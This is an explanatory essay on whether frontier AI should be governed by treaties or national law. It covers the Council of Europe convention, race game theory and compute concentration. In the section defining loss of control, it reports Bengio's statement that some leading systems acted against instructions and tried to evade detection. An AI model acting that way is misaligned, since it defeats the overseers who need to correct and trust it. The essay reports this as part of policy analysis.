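# International or Domestic Rules for AI, and Where Concern about Existential Risk Gains Traction

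## The forums, the risks and the two questions

Governments can agree on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with other states or write their own at home, and they disagree about which they want. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a text in which they asked members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an international institution for the most capable models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

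The clash is over the normative question of whether governments should make the rules at the international or domestic level. People often confuse this with the empirical question of where concern about existential risk (roughly, the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future) gains influence, and why. One answer to the empirical question is that warnings of catastrophe get attention at summits and the UN but have less influence in national politics, where ministers worry about startups and growth.

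Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Someone may believe that only a treaty could deal with the danger and still find that governments act on it mainly through their own laws. A warm reception at the UN also doesn't show that the UN is the right place to write rules, since it may only mean that speeches there require little commitment.

Even people who want AI companies reined in disagree about whether to rely on international or domestic rules. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, would start at home. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs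 fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, whereas the European Union (EU) and the US government could enforce existing laws now and make developers liable. He is worried enough about the industry that he would threaten its executives with prison, but he thinks society is losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He therefore disagrees with the diplomats both about where to regulate and about what the danger is.

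### Frontier models and the countries that host them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of work, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after their first AI summit. The same model may write software, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable today, so a rule that names particular models or fixes a level of capability will quickly become outdated.

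Few countries host a company that builds such models, partly because building them is expensive. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. He called the United States the home of the frontier companies. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* describes China as the other power that dominates the race. President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September that France intends to take part too, as Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

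This concentration matters for both questions. A government with a frontier developer on its soil can, if its law allows, inspect the firm, fine it or stop a release. Most other governments have to rely on the host government, or on the firm's wish to sell in their market. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signers of the September call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Most of the governments asking for an international institution therefore have little direct control over the companies it would oversee. Their signatures alone don't show whether they are more worried than the host governments, or have less to lose from rules and more to gain from a say in making them.

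### Existential, catastrophic and severe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world in which people survive but can never again decide their own future would meet this definition. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes existential risk and covers any risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths. For example, a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it.

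Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The term describes how harm could come about rather than how large it is. Bengio told the Security Council meeting that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Those episodes do not meet the full definition as long as people can still switch the system off and repair it, but they are why the subject has moved from thought experiments to diplomatic briefings. A catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for example if someone used a model that follows instructions to design a biological weapon.

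Diplomats and officials mostly avoid the word "existential". The declaration that governments adopted at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, contains the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Bengio and colleagues, writing for governments that disagree about a great deal, use milder language. They write that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but "could be severe if they materialise". The leaders who signed the September call chose the phrase "serious risks to safety and security".

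Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) describes a speech that month in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres did use the stronger word, naming "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Guterres was speaking for himself, though, and did not need twenty governments to approve his wording. Inequality is also not a risk of extinction, so "existential" here seems to mean something like "extremely important".

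The most likely reason for the milder vocabulary is that more governments can sign a text that uses it. A minister who finds talk of extinction far-fetched may still accept that AI could help someone make a pathogen, and "catastrophic" covers both that worry and a colleague's fear of human extinction. Evidence probably plays a part too, since officials can cite cyberattacks and tests of what models know about biology but have no precedent for human extinction. Lawmakers also have a practical motive, because they can define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or a sum of money and ask a court to apply that definition.

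Vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to how much concern there is. According to Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned the Security Council of "a risk to humanity as a whole". That describes existential risk without using the word "existential", so a search for the word would miss it. A search for "catastrophic" would turn up many passages about cyberattacks and power cuts that were never meant to be about extinction.

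### Levels of rule-making and kinds of commitment

Four levels matter here. The top level consists of universal bodies, above all the UN, where nearly every state has a seat. The second is the AI summits, to which a host government invites other governments, companies and researchers: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The third is coalitions of states, which are smaller, self-selected groups that act without waiting for everyone else. The G7 and G20, two standing groups of large economies, do similar work with a fixed membership. DCNews reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the September call with Finland's president, told reporters he would like both groups to take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. The fourth level is single jurisdictions, which make and enforce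 rules for those within their reach. The EU counts as one here, although it has 27 member states, because its laws bind companies directly.

Knowing whether a forum is international or domestic is enough to identify who takes part, but judging how firmly they have committed to anything requires looking at the kind of document.

A treaty creates legal duties between states, usually in two steps. A government declares its support by signing, but takes on the treaty's full duties only when it ratifies, which often requires a parliamentary vote and new domestic laws. International law forbids a state that has signed but not yet ratified from defeating the treaty's object and purpose (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026).

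According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the non-binding declaration at New Delhi, the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance. The two positions are consistent because a government can endorse a non-binding declaration without taking on legal duties or changing anything at home.

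A company commitment is a promise by a firm about its own conduct. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. A company can usually rewrite its plan, and a regulator can do little about a broken promise unless a law gives it force. Governments and companies sometimes make pledges together. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in Paris on 9 November 2026 they jointly promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that authorities and courts can enforce against a firm without the firm's agreement.

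The main forums compare as follows.

| Forum | Membership | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Resolutions on AI are recommendations |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Can adopt decisions that bind all UN members |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Experts | None; the panel supplies evidence |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Non-binding declarations and company commitments |
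| G7 and G20 | Seven rich democracies; 19 countries with the EU and the African Union | Non-binding statements |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission; open to others | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 20 states and the EU as signatories | Binding on parties after entry into force; only the EU had ratified by October 2026 |
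| European Union | 27 states | Binding law, chiefly the AI Act |
| National governments | One state each | Statutes, executive orders and enforcement |

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Only one entry in the table is a treaty about AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began studying the idea in 2019. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and with outside states including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Council of Europe's list of participants does not include China. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its full name, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, broadly describes its purpose.

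Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with those three things. Article 16 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires them to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, in proportion to the severity and probability of harm. Where appropriate, this includes testing systems before their first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would discuss how to interpret and apply the treaty but would have no power to punish anyone. Each party would report to the conference within two years of joining.

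For frontier models, the exceptions in Article 3 matter more than the treaty's duties. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception will often cover a company that is still training a model or testing it internally, which is the stage that many people who fear loss of control most want monitored. The treaty does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "existential". A government could perhaps consider a risk of mass death under the duty to weigh severity, but the drafters were mainly thinking about discrimination, surveillance, privacy and fair elections.

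Private companies are a further difficulty. Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms they need only "address" the risks, and each party declares how it will do so. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private firms directly. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its own AI Act, so for companies in the EU the international rule is in practice the domestic one. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because governments must still address the risks from private firms, but the treaty leaves them room to do little.

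The convention is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but in October the Dutch Treaty Database still showed only one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May. Entry into force requires five, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. EU member states cannot supply these, because only the EU itself will become a party, as eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The three must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none had ratified as of October. A waiting period of at least three months also applies, so even if four of the signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would start to bind them on 1 April 2027.

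Portfolio offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification takes time because governments must consult ministries and check laws. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would start monitoring them and might gradually develop shared expectations of what the treaty requires. Meanwhile, signatories already get credit for supporting the world's first binding AI treaty. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio draws on, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but for now works mostly as a signal.

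## The case for international rules: harms that cross borders

The main argument for agreeing AI rules between states concerns spillovers, the harms and benefits that one country's decision causes in others. It has four premises:

1. The worst harms from advanced AI cross borders.
2. A national regulator gives foreign victims little weight.
3. A country that regulates alone loses ground to its rivals.
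4. An international agreement can change what each country finds worth doing.

If all four hold, countries that regulate sensibly by their own standards will still end up with more danger than any of them wants. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on any government being reckless or ill-informed.

### The premises, with objections and replies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Llerena (2023) argues that if a rogue AGI threatens humanity's existence, it doesn't matter which state or company builds it first, so every state has an interest in preventing it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA makes a similar case in its textbook chapter *International Governance*, and adds large cyberattacks and economic disruption as harms that cross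 borders.

Much of the harm AI does today is arguably a matter for national police and regulators. The UN scientific panel's first report covers deepfakes, sexual abuse material, fraud and damage to mental health, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026). This narrows the case for international rules without defeating it. Spillovers give governments a reason to negotiate about an engineered pathogen or a system that nobody can stop, but much less reason to negotiate about hiring software.

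Regulators answer to governments, and governments answer to people at home, so foreign victims count for little. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a public goods problem in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. A lower chance of a global AI catastrophe would be a public good. The country that takes precautions bears the burden while every country benefits, so each is tempted to do too little and rely on the rest.

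But a global catastrophe would also kill the regulator's own citizens, so even a purely selfish government has a reason to prevent it. Such a government would still take only the precautions that losses at home justify. If it governs 5% of the world's people and counts only its own dead, it counts about 5% of the harm. For a big enough catastrophe, even that share might justify strong precautions.

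**Regulating alone puts a country at a disadvantage.** CeSIA warns of a race to the bottom, in which governments avoid strict rules for fear of falling behind. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write that the first country to build AGI might gain new markets, influence over standards, and strategic and military advantage.

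They also explain how this could be wrong. A country that comes second may profit from the leader's efforts, and a rushed developer may cause accidents that turn the public against the technology. A country with a large market can also make foreign firms that sell there follow its rules. Defenders of the argument can reply that governments act on the advantage they believe exists, and Abraham and colleagues point to the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership. But if the advantage of speed is mostly imaginary, giving governments better evidence might do as much good as a treaty.

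**An agreement can change the incentives.** Llerena expects safety practices to spread more easily under uniform international rules, because each developer could then expect its competitors to comply. The standard objection is that nobody can force states to comply. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett observes that a state can tax its citizens and order its industries to pollute less, but there is no world government to do the same to states. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worth staying in.

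Some treaties manage this. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, describes Barrett's contrast between two environmental agreements. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only the 38 wealthiest countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Canada accepted a limit, exceeded it by over 30% and faced no penalty. Anomaly thinks the drafting only partly explains the difference, since industry had cheap substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone but not for fossil fuels. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect. Governments want the most capable systems for their economies and armies, and a weaker system is a poor substitute if a rival has a stronger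 one.

### Two countries, strict or lax

Suppose two countries each choose strict or lax rules for AI. A country that chooses lax rules gains 8, but adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 500. One per cent of 500 is 5, so a country that chooses lax rules loses 5 on average from the added risk, and its neighbour loses another 5.

A country gains 8 and loses 5 by choosing lax rules, so it chooses them whatever its neighbour does. It ends up with 3 instead of 0 if the neighbour is strict, and with minus 2 instead of minus 5 if the neighbour is lax. Both countries therefore choose lax rules and end up with minus 2, although both would have had 0 under strict rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Third countries that are equally exposed to the catastrophe do even worse. Each loses 10, gains nothing and has no say in the rules.

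If the loss is 900 instead of 500, a country with lax rules loses 9 from them and still gains only 8. Strict rules are then the better choice even for a country that acts alone, so both countries adopt them without a treaty, which also keeps third countries safe.

The same switch happens if the loss stays at 500 and leaders change their minds about the probability. A leader who thinks lax rules add more than 1.6 percentage points to the risk will choose strict rules at home. A leader who thinks they add less than 0.8 points will want neither strict rules at home nor a treaty, because the 8 outweighs the combined risk even when both countries are lax. The top of the range in which a treaty helps these two governments is therefore just twice the bottom, since the estimate must lie between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

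Opinions about AI differ by far more than that. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". These are guesses about the total risk, not the risk that lax rules add, but they show how wide the range is. If leaders believed the danger were large, self-interest would favour domestic rules. Disagreement about the probability may therefore matter as much as spillover. A government that cares about foreigners may still refuse a treaty because it does not believe the warnings.

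Countries that don't build advanced AI still have reason to object to lax rules. Suppose ten countries would each lose 500 and only two of them build advanced AI. Lax rules do the world more harm than good once they add 0.16 points to the risk. Between 0.16 and 0.8 points, the two builders are content to be lax together, but the other eight countries are worse off. This part of the argument best fits governments without a frontier developer, such as most of those behind the September call. These governments also have the least to offer here, since a deal between the two builders to tighten their rules wouldn't make either of them better off.

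### When one lax country is enough

The argument so far assumes that each country's lax rules add separately to the total danger. This assumption fits hazards such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, where more careless developers lead to more attacks. It fits poorly when countries are racing to build a single world-changing system, because one country's restraint does little to reduce the danger if a rival will build the system anyway.

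In a contrasting example, the loss is still 900, but one lax country adds the whole percentage point and a second adds nothing. The table gives one country's result in each case.

| Version | Both strict | Only this country lax | Only this country strict | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 500, each lax country adds a point | 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Loss of 900, each lax country adds a point | 0 | −1 | −9 | −10 |
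| Loss of 900, one lax country adds the whole point | 0 | −1 | −9 | −1 |

In the bottom row, each country wants to be strict if the other is strict and lax if the other is lax. A country that is strict alone gets minus 9, but would get minus 1 if it were lax too. Even if the loss were 9,000, a strict country facing a lax rival would get minus 90, and becoming lax would still improve that by 8. Great danger therefore no longer makes strictness worthwhile for a country acting alone. The countries are in a coordination game, in which both prefer joint restraint but neither wants to restrain itself alone.

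Abraham and colleagues model this kind of danger. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one will reach AGI first and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. At equal speeds each has a 50% chance of winning, but a slow country facing a fast one has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Accelerating against a slow rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, it is stable for both to go slow, but it is also stable for both to accelerate.

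For example, suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a slow country has a 20% chance of beating a fast one. The dividing line is then 0.3 times 80, or 24. When the harm exceeds 24, each country will be cautious if it expects the other to be. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however great the harm, because the harm will occur either way.

The LessWrong essay argues that whether an agreement is feasible depends on the probability of a disaster that ruins both sides, and on how bad that disaster would be compared with how good it would be to win the race safely. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement becomes feasible once the probability of disaster passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A country's fear of losing the race doesn't change this threshold, even though that fear dominates public argument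 about China. It does affect how much reassurance a government will want before it holds back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar view of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The United States might race to build it in the belief that it would give decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these same beliefs imply a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of loss of control, so each side has good reason to cooperate if it can trust the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation brings the most growth, yet the two end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike worsen the outcome. Conditions for cooperation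 appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks.

These authors mostly agree that fear makes a deal possible but isn't enough, because each government also has to know what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification. They also examine a repeated game in which countries keep choosing until AGI arrives. In that game, the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement if slow development is reasonably beneficial in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seems distant, which is also when governments feel the least need for one.

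### Strategic preemption

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026), a finance scholar at Macquarie University, asks why countries would hurry towards something that might destroy them. Uncertainty usually gives firms a reason to delay investing, because waiting can help them avoid an expensive mistake. Tan argues that waiting loses this value when everyone suffers from the mistake, whoever makes it.

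The game has two identical players, with the United States and China in mind, racing to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and this probability rises with time spent on safety research, though by less and less. If the system is safe, the second player gets a share S of the value, which Tan takes to be close to zero, and the first gets the rest. If it isn't, both lose D. The expected results are:

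- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first when the upper line exceeds the lower one. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out. The trigger value for V is therefore I / ((1 − 2S)π), so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

As an illustration, suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, a disaster would cost each player 1,000, and the player who comes second gets nothing. Each player will then rush to deploy once the system is worth 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected value for that player only when the system is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because rational players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. A planner who cared about both countries would count the disaster twice and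 wait until the system was worth 512.5. Even a country that stayed out of the suicide region would therefore deploy too early for the world's good, because it would not count the harm to foreign victims. If the disaster cost each player 2,000, the trigger would stay at 12.5 and the suicide region would extend to 512.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, because holding back in the AGI race does not keep a country safe. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back its missiles survives, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more reluctant each side is to strike first.

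A country that unilaterally restrains its developers gives up the gains from deploying first but still faces the risk from a rival's system. The pressure to go first is stronger for a country that thinks its own engineers are more careful. If it expects its own system to be safe with 80% probability and the rival's with 70%, and counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000, going first reduces its expected loss by 100. That would justify deploying even a system with no economic value. The people most afraid of AI may therefore race hardest, and Tan interprets Amodei's and Musk's reasons for building frontier systems this way.

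He doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs, and he thinks a limited disaster would fail as a warning for the same reason. He proposes two remedies. The first is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to match the planner's caution, which he admits nobody could pay, though smaller sums would help. The second is to share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the second player about 49% of the value would raise the trigger to the planner's 512.5. Both remedies have to cover both countries. If only one country's regulator demanded a deposit, its developers would wait and the rival country's developers would deploy first.

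How much this should worry anyone who favours domestic rules depends on two assumptions. The cancellation relies heavily on the first, that somebody will deploy. Tan compares going first with coming second, and the chance of disaster is the same in both cases. He leaves out the case in which nobody deploys, which both players would prefer throughout the suicide region. He acknowledges that his game takes the race and the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues study countries that can still choose. If one side's restraint might bring about the other's, the size of the disaster matters again. The disagreement is therefore about whether Washington and Beijing can still influence each other's decisions, which algebra can't settle. The other weak point is the assumption that whoever comes second gets a near-zero share. If followers catch up quickly or buy access to the leader's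 system, the pressure to go first falls.

### Asteroids, smallpox and the climate

Theories of global public goods also address how many countries need to cooperate. Barrett distinguishes three cases in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources.

Deflecting an asteroid takes a "single best effort". If one were about to destroy humanity, a country with the technology would gain enough from deflecting it to pay for the whole job, so international cooperation wouldn't be needed. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might still exist if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts. Slowing climate change depends on everyone's total effort. Barrett thinks this is the hardest case, since each country's emissions are a modest part of the problem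 and each would rather let others cut theirs.

AI safety has parts of each kind. A reliable method for keeping advanced systems under control would resemble the asteroid case, since one laboratory could discover and publish it for everyone. But Anomaly notes that states may put off paying for such a good in the hope that another capable state will do it. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also makes systems more capable, so a government may not want to share it with a rival. Publishing a method also doesn't protect anyone from developers who don't use it.

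Preventing anyone from building an uncontrollable system is a weakest-link problem. Although a single failure ruins everything, Barrett considers the incentives more favorable to cooperation than those for climate change. This is again a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part as long as all the others do theirs. The analogy with smallpox is imperfect because no country hoped to profit by keeping the disease, whereas a country that cheats on an AI agreement may expect to gain wealth and military power. Governments would behave as they did over smallpox only if they feared the disaster more than they wanted those gains.

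### Could two domestic regulators do the job?

Solving a weakest-link problem requires every country's cooperation only if every country could be the weak link. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, or compute, and most of it is in two countries. According to The Next Web, the UN panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has around three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, or about 90% together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gave the same shares for May 2025, so the panel's figures may be more than a year old. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, a chart with data to August 2026, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

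So perhaps two domestic regulators could do most of the regulating without a treaty among 193 states, since their inspectors could reach most of the machines that matter. This objection succeeds against the view that nothing useful can happen until the whole world agrees. Barrett supports it in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, where he finds that inequalities between countries make public goods easier to supply. Blomquist and colleagues likewise say that great powers may form a "privileged group", rich and exposed enough to provide safety out of self-interest.

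They add, however, that great powers acting without coordination may still drive each other to race. The worked example has only two builders, and both choose lax rules when the loss is 500. Concentration means that only two governments have to reach an understanding, but they can still be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Without an understanding, domestic rules in the two countries would be enough only if both governments thought the danger was large and each country's lax rules added separately to that danger. In a race for a single decisive system, each government would also need evidence that the other was holding back.

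The American regulator might be able to manage alone. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates from chip purchases. Tan's analysis also offers some support, since a leader that can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy has no reason to rush and can take its time over safety. That is probably the best case for strict rules in one country, but it holds only as long as the lead lasts. Verification can also backfire near the end of a race, because a country that learns it is about to lose has a reason to deploy something unsafe.

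Other governments have more leverage than their share of compute suggests. Llerena points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML is another key supplier. CeSIA notes that the United States has relied on the Netherlands and Japan to enforce its limits on chip exports to China. A purely domestic American rule would have been much weaker.

The concentration may not last, either. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned facilities includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, three gigawatts in South Korea, and one gigawatt each in France and India. Companies often scale back such plans, and American firms will help run the Abu Dhabi site, which might keep it within reach of US regulators. More efficient training is harder to contain, and CeSIA warns that it weakens any control based on counting chips, because developers can do more with fewer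 of them. If a dangerous system eventually needs only a modest data centre, someone could build it in almost any country, and regulation by the United States and China would no longer be enough.

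## The case for national rules: enforcement, consent and speed

Even when governments agree on international rules, the job of inspecting companies and punishing those that break the rules nearly always falls to a state. Advocates of national AI rules argue that only states can inspect, fine and prohibit, and that a state should use those powers only under rules its own people accept. They add that countries need different things from AI, and that getting 193 of them to agree takes years and produces little. If each country writes its own rules, they argue, everyone can see which ones work.

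Few people deny that states should enforce the rules. The disagreement is about who should set them, and some of these premises are less relevant to that question than they first seem.

### Inspections, fines and blocked apps

National authorities can sometimes act against a foreign AI company quickly and without a new law. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes several cases. In January 2026, the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block xAI's AI assistant, Grok, because of its association with sexually explicit content made without people's consent. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI added safeguards. Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to identify them. In Chile, an environmental court revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre in a drought-stricken region, and Google promised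 a new design cooled by air instead of water.

International bodies have no comparable enforcement powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, but only under agreements that states have accepted, and it can't fine a company.

Many states, however, have these powers only on paper. According to the World Bank, high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which contain and investigate cyberattacks. Only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to FIRST, the leading international association of such teams. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though people often shorten them to "500 against six", as the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill did in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The first counts teams and the second counts countries, and a poor country may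 have a team that hasn't joined FIRST. The gap is still enormous. These teams don't regulate AI developers, but a government without one may struggle even to work out that an AI system has attacked its hospitals.

Regulators are also short of money, particularly in low-income countries. In the World Bank's survey, 43% of data protection authorities in these countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has warned that rules stay on paper unless a dedicated agency enforces them.

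Rich countries also struggle to enforce their rules. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data. Italy has not managed to collect the fine, and Clearview has not deleted the data. Britain gave its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, £100 million over two years. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that the major AI companies spend more than that in a week. Regulators also depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them.

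So the enforcement premise is true, but it mainly helps countries that host a developer or have a market the developer doesn't want to lose. It also doesn't show that each country should write its own rules. A treaty can set a rule and leave each state to enforce it, and states can help each other enforce it. For example, the Australian and British data protection authorities investigated Clearview jointly.

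### Consent and the American objection

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the consent argument from any government. He told the New Delhi summit that AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" and must therefore be local. He said international efforts are either purely symbolic or take away a country's self-determination. He argued that centralised control makes governments more likely to use AI for tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential he thinks the world left unrealised for decades.

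Kratsios called safeguards necessary for the public to trust AI, and said he preferred rules for particular sectors and uses. The national framework he described would protect children, intellectual property, workers and communities, and would prevent censorship, but he did not list protection against catastrophic risk among its aims.

Voters can remove a legislature that passes a bad law, but not an international secretariat. A bad national law also does most of its damage in one country, which can repeal it, while a bad global rule may stay in place until many governments agree to change it. International commitments can restrict regulators as well as companies. The World Bank warns that digital trade agreements increasingly protect companies from having to disclose source code and algorithms, which can stop a government from auditing an AI system that it has a democratic right to regulate.

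Countries have different needs. Many speech systems fail to recognise Caribbean English and Creole languages, according to the Jamaican minister Andrew Wheatley in the Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026). An American agency's test designed for American English would miss this failure. Existing laws on privacy, health and consumer protection also vary, so a new AI law should fill different gaps in each country.

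This is a much weaker reason for different rules on engineered pathogens, since what people want there hardly differs between countries. Governments might still disagree about how much risk to accept. A poor country could reasonably accept more than a rich one for the sake of faster growth or better medicine, but if the danger crosses borders, it also imposes that risk on its neighbours.

It isn't clear that anyone at the UN is proposing what Kratsios rejects. Gill, who works for UN Secretary-General António Guterres, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that national action is "indispensable". He wants cooperation to make national approaches stronger and more compatible without imposing a single model. The risk framework Guterres has proposed is neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics.

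Kratsios could answer that this makes it purely symbolic, but his two options leave out a lot. For example, governments could agree to report serious AI incidents to each other in the same format. Each would get useful information and remain free to decide how to respond.

The United States doesn't oppose everything global. At the same summit, it signed a declaration with India promising a "global approach to AI" that would be "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Free Malaysia Today reports. This is consistent with its objection to global rules, since a shared approach doesn't require a global regulator. Still, the objection seems to be partly to what global rules would probably contain, and only partly to their being global.

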